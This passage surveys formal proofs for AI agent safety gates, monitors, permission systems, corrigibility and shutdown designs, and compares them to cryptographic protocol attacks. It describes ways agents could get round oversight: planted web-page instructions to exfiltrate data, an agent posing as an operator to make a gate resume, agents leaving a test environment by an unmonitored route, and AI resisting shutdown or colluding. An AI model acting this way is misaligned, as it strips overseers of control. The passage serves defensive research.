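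Katz recommends checking for such deadlocks with a verification tool after adding each rule. Another safeguard is to keep one action that no rule may forbid. One of Katz's rules for a job scheduler can never cause a deadlock because it always lets the scheduler "pass" and start no new job. That keeps the software running, although a scheduler that always passes gets no work done.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

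*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a fail-closed gate for AI agents, with machine-checked proofs. The kernel is a separate program that authorises an agent's actions. Four checkpoints stand between the agent and the outside world, and an action goes ahead only if all four permit it. The agent refuses to start if it cannot reach the kernel.

The main theorem is

∀σ. (gate_ok(σ) ∧ fail_closed_config(σ)) ⇒ (allow(σ) ∧ ¬transport_error(σ)).

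The property makes sense if "gate_ok" means that the gate lets the action through. It then requires that whenever a gate configured to fail closed lets an action through, the decision was "allow" and no communication error occurred. Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, proved that no state in the model violates this property.

A gate that refuses every action satisfies the theorem vacuously, because the situation on the left-hand side never arises. Dobrin and Chmiel therefore ran a separate check, which confirmed that the model can reach a fail-open configuration. This shows that the theorem's condition about configuration excludes something. It does not show that a fail-closed gate ever lets an action through, so it does not rule out a useless gate that refuses everything. Dobrin and Chmiel also report non-vacuity proofs for individual gates, but do not state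 the formulas.

Another set of proofs covers part of the running code. A circuit breaker on the agent's side stops sending requests to the kernel after repeated failures and refuses actions instead. After a waiting period, it sends a single trial request. As in an electrical circuit, "closed" means that requests can flow and "open" means that they cannot. A tool called Kani checked the function that decides whether a request may proceed, for every possible input. It confirmed four properties:

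- While the breaker is open and the waiting period has not ended, it refuses every request.
- An open breaker permits a request only after the waiting period.
- While a half-open breaker is waiting for the result of a trial request, it refuses another.
- The breaker permits a request only if it is closed, if it is half-open with no trial under way, or if it is open and the waiting period has ended.

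The breaker has three states and the function has two other yes-or-no inputs, so there are only twelve cases. The proof's main advantage is that it covers the same function the production software calls, rather than a separate model that could stop matching the code. But as Dobrin and Chmiel describe them, the four properties only limit when the function may permit a request, so a function that always refused would satisfy all of them.

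Tests provide evidence that the kernel permits useful work. In a replica of a production system, an adversarial program attempted 1,000 changes to a self-improving AI system. The kernel blocked all 704 attempts to change the safety-critical core and allowed the other 296, which were benign. After the operator's kill switch was engaged, the kernel blocked all 300 further attempts, including 91 benign ones. A kill switch should block benign changes, because it is meant to halt the system without first determining which actions are harmful, but this means that anyone who can trigger it can halt all useful work.

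Dobrin and Chmiel state several limits on these results. Their tests cover only the types of attack they tried, and assume that the attacker cannot read the operator's signing key or change the settings of the program that manages the kernel's policies. The tests recorded the kernel's decisions but did not confirm that the changes it authorised persisted. The code that handles signed authorisations, evaluates policies and maintains the log has tests but no proofs. The developers had not yet commissioned outside specialists to attack a live deployment.

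They also leave denial of service to the operator, conceding that "the outage itself is real". Requiring four checkpoints makes outages harder to avoid, much as requiring four key-holders to sign would. If each checkpoint independently worked 99.9% of the time, all four would work together only about 99.6% of the time. The checkpoints also depend on the same kernel. An attacker who exhausts the kernel's resources can halt everything, and one who takes it over could make it approve every request, although the signed log is meant to expose this afterwards.

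Heavy traffic could threaten safety as well as availability. Dobrin and Chmiel found that the kernel slowed down in a brief trial with 100 simultaneous requests, and they have not measured the load at which it starts dropping requests. They think the proofs settle that the kernel fails closed under load, but they still list two things to confirm: that it never treats a dropped request as permission, and that an overloaded circuit breaker still has an accurate record of whether the kernel is reachable. The Kani proof takes the breaker's state as an input, so it cannot establish that this state is up to date.

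## What has been proved about mechanisms that limit or stop AI agents?

The Unfireable Safety Kernel is one of several gates for AI agents whose designers published machine-checked proofs in 2026. Most of these proofs assume nothing about the AI's training, goals or ability. A few other theorems instead describe an agent whose own goals would lead it to accept a shutdown.

### Proofs that trust nothing about the AI

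Five projects cover different kinds of mechanism. Moon and Varshney verified a framework, the software that turns a language model's output into actions. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) models the checks in a workflow system called Mashin. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) sets rules for agents that look for security holes in websites. These agents have to attack their client's site but no others. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deals with permissions that an agent can use up, such as permission to send one email. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) protect an agent's long-term memory against planted instructions.

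| Work | Property proved | Attacker | Liveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | Every action that takes effect obeys rules about files, tools and number of steps | An AI that may choose any action the interface offers | None |
| McCann | No outside effect happens before a check has run | Any program written in the system's own instructions | None; a refused program hangs |
| David and colleagues | Every action let through satisfies a contract on targets, methods, budgets and disclosure | Any agent, including one that a hostile website has hijacked | None; explicitly out of scope |
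| Shivakumar and colleagues | Calls stay within their permissions, and certified policy changes keep old workflows possible | An agent that deliberately proposes forbidden calls, or an outsider who plants instructions in its documents | None |
| Jiang and colleagues | Sensitive tools receive only values that the user typed or somebody approved | Someone who controls web pages, files and tool outputs | None in the two integrity theorems |

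All five depend on complete mediation.

### Carrying a guarantee from a simple model to a detailed one

The main theorem in Moon and Varshney's work concerns two state machines. An abstract machine describes what the framework may do. A detailed machine follows the framework's actual loop of receiving an action and carrying it out. The theorem has two premises:

- The abstract machine obeys the policy at every step, whatever sequence of actions the AI sends.
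- The detailed machine refines the abstract one. They start in matching states, every detailed step has a matching abstract step for the same action, and if the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

Every run of the detailed machine therefore obeys the policy, no matter which AI chooses the actions. Given the same actions, the abstract machine produces a run that matches the detailed one step by step. The abstract machine obeys the policy for every sequence of actions, so each matching step of the detailed machine obeys it too.

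Moon and Varshney applied this to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework, through an interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. They made four runs using two sample workflows, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. Dafny, the verification tool, accepted every final proof and took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow.

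The small interface helps keep the proofs manageable, because a wider one needs more cases. Moon and Varshney have not yet tried a framework with dozens of kinds of action. Which actions the interface includes matters more than how many. If one of them is "run any shell command", the guarantee is no stronger than the rule about shell commands.

The step limit comes closest to a stopping guarantee. It is a safety property that caps the length of a run without anyone pressing a switch. But it counts steps rather than time, so an agent stuck in an endless tool call would never reach it. As with the gate without its Admit row, a framework that rejected every action would also satisfy the theorem.

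### Proofs that establish less than they seem to

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow. This creates a risk that the model reads the code and writes a "specification" that merely describes what the code already does. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the code from the model while it wrote the safety property. For comparison, they also let it see the code. Every result then had to pass three checks:

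- The text must be valid Dafny.
- If a program removes most of the proof's main invariant and empties its lemmas, verification must fail.
- If a language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, verification must fail.

One generated specification passed all three even though one of its safety rules restricted nothing. In the document lookup workflow, the risky action was reading a document, and the code checked each document against an allowed list. The specification template had fields only for file paths and tool calls, not documents. The model that could see the code identified the mismatch and left the record of tool calls unchanged at every step. The record was therefore always empty, which made the rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" true. Dafny accepted the proof, but no proved rule limited which documents the agent could read.

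The model that could not see the code did better because it used the tool-call field as a stand-in for documents, which gave the rule something to restrict. The checks missed the empty rule because they damaged the proof as a whole, and other parts of the proof were not empty. Moon and Varshney conclude that each rule needs a further check to confirm that some run of the model puts an entry in the list that the rule restricts.

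Shivakumar and colleagues build a related precaution into their analyser, which searches a finite model of the agent's tools up to a chosen number of steps. It looks separately for a forbidden run and for a useful one. If it completes the search and finds neither, it returns "vacuous" instead of "safe".

A theorem can also be weaker than its name suggests without being vacuous. McCann reports 454 theorems in the proof assistant Rocq, with no unproved steps, and counts 30 of them as core results. The main theorem is that every program run through Mashin's checks is "governance-safe". The formal definition tracks this with a flag that starts as false and is set to true by a governance check. Outside effects are allowed only while the flag is true.

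A check sets the flag to true whether the answer is yes or no, and nothing in the definition sets it back to false. A program that ran one check, was refused and then sent a thousand emails would therefore count as safe. McCann proves that a program with an outside effect before any check is unsafe, but the definition doesn't require permission for every effect.

The modelled system is stricter than this definition. It runs four checks before every instruction, and if any fails, the program loops forever without doing anything. A separate theorem about the system's interpreter shows that a refused instruction has no outside effect. Anyone relying on these proofs needs that theorem and the definition of the checks as well as the main result.

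### What the proof checker confirms

David and colleagues give the example of a security firm that may test any subdomain of example.com. Its agent may send only GET and HEAD web requests, at most 10,000 in total, and may report its findings only to the operator's dashboard. A monitor lets an action through if it passes five checks: the target is in scope, the contract allows this kind of action, no rule forbids it, the budget covers it, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved place.

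Suppose a page on the client's site contains hidden text telling the agent to send its findings to evil.com. If the agent tries to comply, the monitor blocks the transfer because evil.com is out of scope, so the monitor does not have to recognise the text as an attack.

The main theorem is that the admitted actions satisfy the contract, whatever the agent proposes. The invariant in the proof is that the record of admitted actions satisfies the contract. A refusal leaves the record unchanged, and an admitted action has passed all five tests against the record. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

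Lean does not confirm that the monitor sees what really happens. David and colleagues list three things that the operator has to establish separately:

- Every real effect of the kinds covered produces a correct record.
- Every record reaches the monitor before the effect happens, and a refusal prevents the effect.
- The record includes every disclosure that the operator wants to control.

These conditions affect where the monitor can go. A monitor in the operating system can identify the server a request is going to, but encryption hides whether the request is a GET or a POST. To enforce the firm's rule, the monitor has to inspect requests before they are encrypted. The records also leave out the content of requests, so an agent could hide a stolen password inside a permitted request and the theorem would still be true.

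David and colleagues show that no general method can remove the need for monitoring by certifying each new tool in advance, if the tools are written in an ordinary programming language. For any program *P*, somebody could write a tool that simulates *P* and makes a forbidden request if *P* finishes. A method that could always determine whether a tool is free of forbidden requests could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A monitor avoids this problem because it only has to check the current action.

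### Does permitted work still get done?

McCann (2026), in *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures*, proves that if every one of Mashin's checks passes, a program returns the same result and has the same outside effects, in the same order, as it would without checks. This resembles the transparency that Ligatti and colleagues require of monitors, but the theorem covers only runs in which every check passes, so it would hold even if the checks rejected everything.

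In this design, a refusal makes the program hang, which McCann describes as trading liveness for safety. An attacker could therefore interrupt the agent's work by tricking it into attempting just one forbidden action. In Moon and Varshney's framework, by contrast, a refused action has no effect and the AI can try something else.

Tests of Mashin against its formal specification also found a bug that blocked permitted work. On the 188th random input, the running system refused a command that the specification allowed, because the permissions table was missing an entry. Proving only that a system blocks forbidden actions would not rule out this bug. After the repair, McCann found no disagreements between the system and the specification in more than 70,000 random tests.

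Shivakumar and colleagues prove a stronger result about permitted work, which concerns changes to an agent's permissions. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under permission 1 and file A once under permission 2. For each request, the monitor uses the first permission that fits and still has uses left. The agent can therefore delete A and then B.

Widening a permission can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose an administrator widens permission 1 to cover either file. Deleting A then uses up permission 1, and permission 2 does not cover B, so the agent can no longer delete B afterwards. But it can now try to delete A twice, which the old rules did not allow.

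The theorem shows that raising a limit, adding permissions at the end of the list, or reordering permissions that never cover the same request cannot block an old task. For other changes, Lean can check a proposed matching between the old and new counters. If the check succeeds, the new permissions allow the next call whenever the old ones would have. Shivakumar and colleagues tested the method on 51 changes they had written themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved the old tasks and none of the 30 that did not.

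A change to an agent's permissions can keep every old task possible and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit from one email to two permits a second email that the old limit would have blocked. Keeping a task possible also doesn't guarantee that it will finish. If the agent may send a report once and the mail server fails, the attempt still uses up the permission, so the report may never arrive. This rule is sensible when nobody can tell whether the email left before the failure, because a retry might send it twice.

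### When the guarantee rests on an approval

Jiang and colleagues consider an agent that reads a web page, saves a note about it and uses the note weeks later. An attacker who wrote the page could have planted a false payment address in that note. In their design, the model that plans and acts receives only a placeholder for untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text. A gate releases a value to the first model only after a person or a checking program has approved exactly what the gate displays.

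Two theorems have been proved about the gate. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved, character for character, for that tool. The second is that the agent behaves identically in two runs with the same user input and random choices but different untrusted text, provided the gate displays the same things and receives the same decisions in both. Untrusted text can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays.

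The theorems do not cover an approver whom an attacker deceives. Approvals are also reusable, so once the user has approved an address for the payment tool, the agent can use that address with the tool again for another purpose without asking. Agenra has a narrower approval, which covers one call with its exact details and expires once the agent makes it, even if the tool then fails. This gives the approver more control but requires more decisions. Like Fernandez's Accountability Proof Block, both designs can wait forever if nobody answers.

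An approval step is useful only if the action waits for the decision. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none fully met this requirement. Five of them let a person approve an action before it happens, but in all five the pause held back one branch of the agent's work while an action on a parallel branch could still go ahead. A person could therefore click "reject" after the action had already happened. The sixth framework only offers review afterwards, so this test did not apply to it, but it failed on other stop controls.

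In experiments designed to test this weakness with real models, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. Such failures should be rarer in everyday use. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so no parallel action was pending.

Khan also built a separate gate that holds every action until the decision arrives, and verified a model of its core. In tests, the gate blocked all the measured failures, as long as every action went through it. Its requirements are all safety properties: nothing happens during the pause, a rejected action never happens, no action happens twice, and nothing happens after a cancellation or timeout. Khan deliberately left out the liveness requirement that somebody eventually decides on each held action.

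### An agent that prefers to wait for permission

The proofs so far would hold even if the agent tried to defeat the gate. Researchers on corrigibility instead try to design an agent that has no incentive to resist correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses a definition of corrigibility with five conditions: the agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the shutdown switch, does not try to press it itself, creates only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise does its job.

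Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent multiplies its score on each goal by a weight and adds the results. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer to people.

The basic theorem covers a one-round game in which the agent can act at once and disable the switch, wait for a person to say yes or no, or shut itself down. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and the other two moves score −1. Suppose the weights are 10 for deference, 7 for preserving the switch, 6 for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 1 for the task, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. An agent that acts at once then loses 20 points on deference compared with waiting. It could gain at most 12 points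 on truthfulness, 5 on avoiding irreversible effects and 2 on the task, and it gains nothing on preserving the switch. These gains total at most 19 points, so waiting is always the best choice.

Real agents learn their goals imperfectly, and a second theorem allows for this. Let *m* be the largest error in the learned total score, and let *e* be the number of points by which the agent's plan falls short of the best one. Then

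probability of failure ≤ *C* × (*e* + 4*m*),

where a failure means acting without permission, shutting itself down, lying or doing something irreversible. The constant *C* depends on three margins. In the example, the margin for waiting is 20 − 19 = 1, and the margin for honesty is 12 − 5 − 2 = 5. If every irreversible action loses at least half a point before weighting, the margin for avoiding such actions is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. Adding the reciprocals gives *C* = 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If *e* and *m* are both 0.01, the bound is 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.16.

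An error of 0.01 is tiny here, because the total score can range over 46 points, yet the theorem still allows a 16% chance of failure. The theorem also requires *m* to be the worst-case error over every possible situation, which is a stronger condition than the average (mean-squared) error mentioned in Nayebi's abstract. An agent with a very small average error could still be badly wrong in one rare situation, perhaps one an attacker has set up, and tests on a sample of situations cannot rule that out.

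An agent that always waits can still do harm if people approve harmful actions. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, and adds two conditions to connect them. "Vigilance" requires the person to press the switch whenever, judging from what they can see, the action would be worse than stopping. A tired reviewer who approves everything violates this condition. "Caution" requires that shutting down at the start is not itself harmful on average. If both conditions hold and the average task score is 0.5 when nothing fails, the example agent does no net harm as long as *e* + 4*m* is at most about 0.10.

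A third theorem extends the results to agents that act over many rounds and create successors, provided that the successors inherit the same goals. Its conditions are much harder to meet. Let γ be how much the agent now values one point in the next round, and let *S* be the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by the largest possible task score. Each margin has to exceed 2*S*γ/(1 − γ). The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is always smaller than that goal's weight, and *S* is more than four times that weight, so γ must be below 1/9, which means the agent would have to care very little about anything beyond the current round.

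The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. Over *T* rounds it includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1), which exceeds 6,500 after five rounds if γ is below 1/9. The condition for net benefit is even stricter, because the worst round must be as good as the best possible one, and even then the formula allows no error. As stated in 2025, the theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for an agent that works for hours.

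These results also assume that the person in the game always answers and that pressing the switch always leads to shutdown. The theorems show that the agent leaves the decision to the person, so a designer would still need a theorem like the gate's liveness theorem to show that the machine then stops. They also don't cover an agent whose goals an attacker has rewritten. Nayebi uses essentially the same construction as for uncertified tools to prove that no program can decide, for every such agent, whether it will ever misbehave.

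### An agent that wants to be switched off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses making shutdown the AI's main goal, a more unusual idea that other researchers had also proposed. The AI's secondary goal is to be helpful, which it pursues only while it cannot reach the off-switch.

The design places one sandbox, an enclosure that limits what software can reach, inside another, with the off-switch between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any dangerous ability can escape it. For example, developers worried about the AI gaining free access to the internet could set up a web page that releases it from the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits the page. An AI that gained such access would visit the page and switch itself off. A weaker AI could not get out, so it would do useful work instead.

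For an AI with dangerous abilities, this would provide something that most gates lack, a stop that does not depend on anybody noticing the danger. The case for it amounts to an informal theorem. People stay safe from such systems if:

- every dangerous ability gives the AI a quick way to reach the switch, before it can use that ability to do harm;
- the AI values shutdown above everything else and pursues it quickly, without side effects;
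- the switch really shuts it down;
- developers do not respond by building a stronger system, or one that finds it harder to shut itself down.

The last premise is doubtful, because a company whose most capable model keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer raises this objection and worries about an arms race in which developers accept growing risks. Even careful developers who study each shutdown before continuing would probably encounter a dangerous ability they had not foreseen. Conitzer points out that the same problem affects any plan to shut down an AI when something alarming happens. If developers continue anyway, the design still gives them a warning, but it stops the AI only temporarily.

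The other premises have problems too, and Conitzer presents the idea as far from watertight:

- The AI might choose a destructive way to shut down, or first create other AIs to make sure that it stays off.
- It might be unable to leave the inner sandbox but still able to manipulate people through its text messages. The developers would then have made the inner sandbox too strong.
- Earlier training to complete every task might lead it to delay the shutdown and make major changes in the world first.
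- It might help similar AIs to shut down, reasoning that they would then probably do the same for it.
- People might come to depend on an AI that worked well for years, and then it might find a way to switch itself off.

Conitzer suggests adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures as a failsafe. Even then, one cannot prove in general that the goal does no harm, because it might shut down an AI that would have been beneficial. Proving this would require assuming that people want every AI with worrying abilities to shut down, including those that would have done good.

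## What do the proofs assume about the attacker and the surroundings?

Designers of safety mechanisms for AI agents rely on premises about the world outside the program, for example that every action passes through the gate, that nobody can forge a signature, and that a person answers when asked. A proof checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from these premises. If one of them is false, the theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the system in use.

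Two theorems about the same mechanism may assume different surroundings. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) points out that nobody can prove a protocol ever finishes if an attacker can delete messages, as the standard Dolev–Yao attacker can. The gate's liveness theorem applies only once the stop command has arrived, so the operator needs a network that delivers it. A proof that nobody can forge the command usually allows for an attacker who could delete it. Even with both proofs, the designer has no guarantee that the gate stops while such an attacker controls the network.

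### Honest participants

Needham and Schroeder's *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (1978) presents a protocol that lets two users confirm each other's identity over an untrusted network. Four of its seven messages fetch public keys from a server, so only three are needed if Ann and Ben already have each other's keys. As before, lock(Ben, *M*) is a message that only Ben can unlock.

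1. Ann sends Ben lock(Ben, *a* + "Ann"), where *a* is a random number she has just generated.
2. Ben replies with lock(Ann, *a* + *b*), where *b* is a new random number of his own.
3. Ann sends Ben lock(Ben, *b*).

Ann and Ben each conclude that they are talking to the other, because only Ben could have unlocked *a* and only Ann could have unlocked *b*.

In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) analysed the protocol with rules about what each participant is entitled to believe. Under one rule, Ben may conclude that an encrypted message came from Ann if it contains a secret that he believes only the two of them know. They assumed that Ann believes *a* is a secret between her and Ben, and that Ben believes the same about *b*. They derived that Ben may come to believe that Ann regards *a* as their shared secret, and that Ann may come to believe that Ben regards *b* the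 same way. They also found that the participants have to assume the keys from the server are current, which is a weakness.

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how a dishonest user could defeat the protocol, which had appeared seventeen years earlier. In the attack, Ann starts a session with Zed, a dishonest but otherwise ordinary user of the network.

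1. Ann sends Zed lock(Zed, *a* + "Ann").
2. Zed unlocks it and, posing as Ann, sends Ben lock(Ben, *a* + "Ann").
3. Ben replies with lock(Ann, *a* + *b*). Zed cannot read this, but he intercepts it and forwards it to Ann.
4. Ann finds *a* inside, takes the message for Zed's reply and sends him lock(Zed, *b*).
5. Zed unlocks *b* and sends Ben lock(Ben, *b*).

Ben now believes he is talking to Ann. If Ben is a bank, Zed can pose as Ann and ask it to transfer £1,000 to him. Suppose instead that Ben is a gate that uses this protocol, Ann is an operator and Zed is an AI agent with its own key. Once the operator opens a routine session with the agent, the agent can pose as the operator and tell the gate to resume.

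In this run, the conclusion about Ann's beliefs is false, because she regards *a* as a secret between her and Zed. The derivation assumed that only Ann and Ben knew *b*, but Ann has passed *b* to Zed. Burrows and colleagues had excluded such cases, writing that they made "no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal".

Lowe later called their analysis an incorrect proof. Paulson defends the protocol, and recalls that Needham was annoyed by the attack. Needham and Schroeder had offered their service to users who "choose to communicate securely", and they assumed an intruder who controlled the network but was not one of its users. The protocol is correct under those assumptions. Paulson has the stronger case on logic, since both exclusions were in print, and he adds that almost nobody seems to have noticed the stated assumptions. But nobody running a large network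 can ensure that all its users are honest, so those who relied on the protocol there needed a stronger theorem.

To repair the protocol, Ben adds his name to his reply, which becomes lock(Ann, *a* + *b* + "Ben"). If Zed forwards it, Ann stops because she expects Zed's name. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) used a model checker to test whether, in each version, Ben accepts a session with Ann only if Ann has started one with Ben. The checker found the attack on the original, but found none on the repaired version with one user on each side and a single run each. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

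Lowe's proof assumes that secret keys stay secret and that the attacker cannot cut an encrypted message into separately encrypted pieces. Some ways of encrypting long messages, such as cipher block chaining, can allow this, and Lowe warns that the proof is not valid for them.

### A property that left something out

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh session key. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) separately verified each part of the Wi-Fi security standard, including this handshake. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that the handshake could still be attacked, using a method now known as KRACK.

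A white paper also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that the attack does not contradict the proofs. The proofs establish that the session key stays private and that the device and the access point have confirmed each other's identity. Both remain true during the attack, because the attacker neither learns the session key nor impersonates anyone in the handshake.

The device encrypts each packet using the key and a packet number, and it must never use the same pair twice. It installs the key and starts numbering its packets after receiving the third handshake message. If the fourth message is lost, the access point resends the third. An attacker can trigger this by blocking the fourth message, and a vulnerable device then reinstalls the key and restarts its packet numbers.

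In the usual encryption method, the key and the packet number determine a string of bits *k*. The device combines *k* with the message *m* by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If two messages share the same *k*, an eavesdropper can combine the encrypted versions and cancel it:

(*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

An attacker who can guess *m*₁, perhaps because it is a standard request, can then work out *m*₂ without the key.

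Researchers had also proved the encryption method secure, as long as packet numbers never repeat. But the handshake proofs did not model when a device installs the key, so nobody had proved that the handshake met this condition. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found variants of the attack that bypassed their own first countermeasures.

*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (2020) describes the first model detailed enough to detect KRACK. It combines the handshake with the encryption, the group keys and a sleep mode, and it lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. The attack appears when the model has no countermeasures. The researchers proved that the keys stay secret when suitable countermeasures are included.

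A gate could have a similar gap. Suppose its designer proves that only operators can sign approvals and that the gate accepts each approval once, but the model leaves out restarts. If a restart erases the list of used approvals, an attacker can resend an old one and make the same payment go out twice, even though the theorem about signatures is still true.

### Channels missing from the model

Suppose the gate asks for an eight-digit code and compares it digit by digit, stopping at the first mistake. A designer can prove that the gate refuses every wrong code. But an attacker who times the refusals can tell how many leading digits were right, and so needs at most 80 guesses instead of 100 million. The proof does not cover this attack because its model of the gate leaves out how long each refusal takes.

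Processors can leak information through timing even when the program looks careful. In January 2018, researchers disclosed a family of attacks called Spectre, which exploit the way processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies inside a public table before reading it. An attacker asks for a position beyond the end:

1. The processor guesses that the check will pass and reads ahead, picking up a secret byte.
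2. Still working ahead, it uses that byte to choose which of 256 places in memory to load.
3. It discovers that the check has failed and discards the results. The place it loaded stays in the cache, a small and fast memory.
4. The attacker times access to each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the byte.

The instructions the program completes still never read beyond the table, and the secret still never affects the program's output, so theorems about these two properties remain true. The theorems don't cover an attacker who can time memory accesses unless the model includes the cache and the time each access takes.

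The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, proved that separated programs cannot pass information to each other, but they excluded timing channels from the proof. They and other researchers have since worked on time protection, in which the kernel gives each group of programs its own part of the shared cache. When the kernel switches between groups, it clears the processor's remaining caches and prediction tables. It also makes every switch take the same amount of time, so that programs can't learn anything from how long the clearing takes.

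Proving that this works does not require knowing how long each instruction takes, only that the time depends solely on processor state that the kernel has divided between the groups or cleared. This is an assumption about hardware, and researchers have found processors on which software could not clear all the relevant state. Time protection also separates only the groups from one another, so it does not stop a Spectre attack by one program on another in the same group.

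### Idealised cryptography

In *Governable AI*, Wang and colleagues use digital signatures to ensure that a computer loads only an approved copy of the module that checks an AI's commands. The signature covers the module's hash, or fingerprint. Their proof states the premise that different files never share a fingerprint as

hash(*x*) = hash(*y*) ↔ *x* = *y*,

which no real hash function satisfies, because there are more possible files than fingerprints and some files must share one.

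Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their text that such a match, called a collision, has an extremely small probability, but their formula allows no exception. Read literally, their theorem is vacuous because it applies only to a kind of hash function that cannot exist.

The premise also implicitly limits the attacker's computing power. Wang and colleagues assume the AI has "infinite intelligence", meaning complete knowledge of the system and the ability to find the best strategy. An AI with unlimited computing power could try files until one matched the approved fingerprint, so the conclusion is plausible only for an AI that can compute a limited number of fingerprints. For a 256-bit hash function that behaves like a random one, an attacker who computes 2⁸⁰ fingerprints, about a trillion trillion, has at most a 2⁻⁹⁷ chance of finding any two that match.

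A computational proof avoids the false premise by putting this limit into the conclusion. Suppose the attacker gets the computer to load a module *y* that nobody approved. The computer must have accepted a signature on hash(*y*). If the approved signer never signed that fingerprint, the attacker has forged a signature. If the signer did sign it, it was for some other file *x*, so *x* and *y* are a collision. Therefore

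Pr(wrong module loaded) ≤ Pr(forged signature) + Pr(collision found).

The designer then assumes that both terms on the right are tiny for an attacker with limited time. Since collisions exist, some short program prints one, even if nobody knows which program it is. Cryptographers therefore usually state the assumption for a hash function chosen at random from a large family, so that an attacker cannot have a collision ready in advance.

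Designers idealise cryptography because it makes proofs much simpler, often simple enough for software to carry out. Paulson adds that no protocol would be secure if the encryption were weak, and that the attacks of interest bypass encryption instead of breaking it. The attack Lowe discovered supports the second point, since the attacker, Zed, never breaks the encryption.

But Paulson also describes a case where the idealisation led him to miss a serious flaw. He had verified a protocol that distributes session keys to a chain of users. The real protocol hid the keys using exclusive-or, which his method could not handle, so he modelled proper encryption instead. In the real protocol, any user who cheated could obtain all the session keys distributed in that run.

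A second proof can sometimes remove the idealisation. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved that Lowe's repaired protocol is secure against active attacks when built from standard cryptographic methods with their own security proofs.

### Complete mediation

In July 2026, AI agents left a test environment by a route that its monitor did not cover. The developer had tested the environment but had not proved it secure. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses the case to explain that a developer who puts an untrusted program behind a monitor no longer has to prove that the program is harmless, but has to show that every way out passes through the monitor.

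If the routes are few enough to list, somebody can check each one, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the deployed system. Untested routes stay open, however many tests the system passes, if nobody can list them all. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system to have a safety proof before it is deployed. They also warn that the match between the model and the deployed system needs special attention, because an adversary will test it.

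In *Governable AI*, Wang and colleagues argue that an AI cannot bypass their checking module because the operating system lets only that module use the ports that control the machinery. They trust the operating system because a security chip checks it when the computer starts, and they trust the chip because they assume there are no physical attacks. In their prototype, the operating system identifies the protected port by its file name. It refused to let a test program open that file, but the test does not rule out access to the port under another name.

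### People

A theorem whose guarantee starts when someone presses stop doesn't limit the harm done before then. Wang and colleagues note that people need at least 100 milliseconds to begin a physical action, and a 3 GHz processor core completes 300 million cycles in that time. Noticing the problem usually takes far longer. If a mechanism waits for a decision, as Fernandez's does, its designer also has to assume that somebody eventually makes it.

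Signature proofs assume that key-holders keep their keys secret. Wang and colleagues store each key in a chip that never exports it, which makes copying hard. But the chip signs whatever fingerprint it receives, so a bribed or deceived signer still produces a valid signature. Paulson recalls advice from Robert Morris, then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency: "Never forget the three B's: Burglary, Bribery and Blackmail." Paulson considers these irrelevant to cryptographic protocols, which is fair when proving a theorem about messages, but an operator choosing who may restart an AI agent has to consider all three. Requiring several signatures helps only while the attacker controls fewer signers than the required number, and it makes a lost key more damaging, as the cryptologists' failed election in 2025 showed.

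People must also judge correctly. Wang and colleagues assume that some set of rules would turn every command from the AI into an acceptable one. This assumption is weak, because if every situation has at least one acceptable command, the rules could ignore the AI and issue that command. But their proof also needs the signers to have found and signed such a set of rules. If they sign inadequate rules, the cryptography protects those rules from change. Wang and colleagues place the quality of the rules outside their work, and point out that people can update the rules as new risks appear.

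### What a running system can check

An operator can discover a false assumption during use only if its failure leaves evidence that somebody records. For most of these assumptions, the evidence covers only part of what the theorem needs:

| Assumption | What the operator can check | What the operator cannot check |
|---|---|---|
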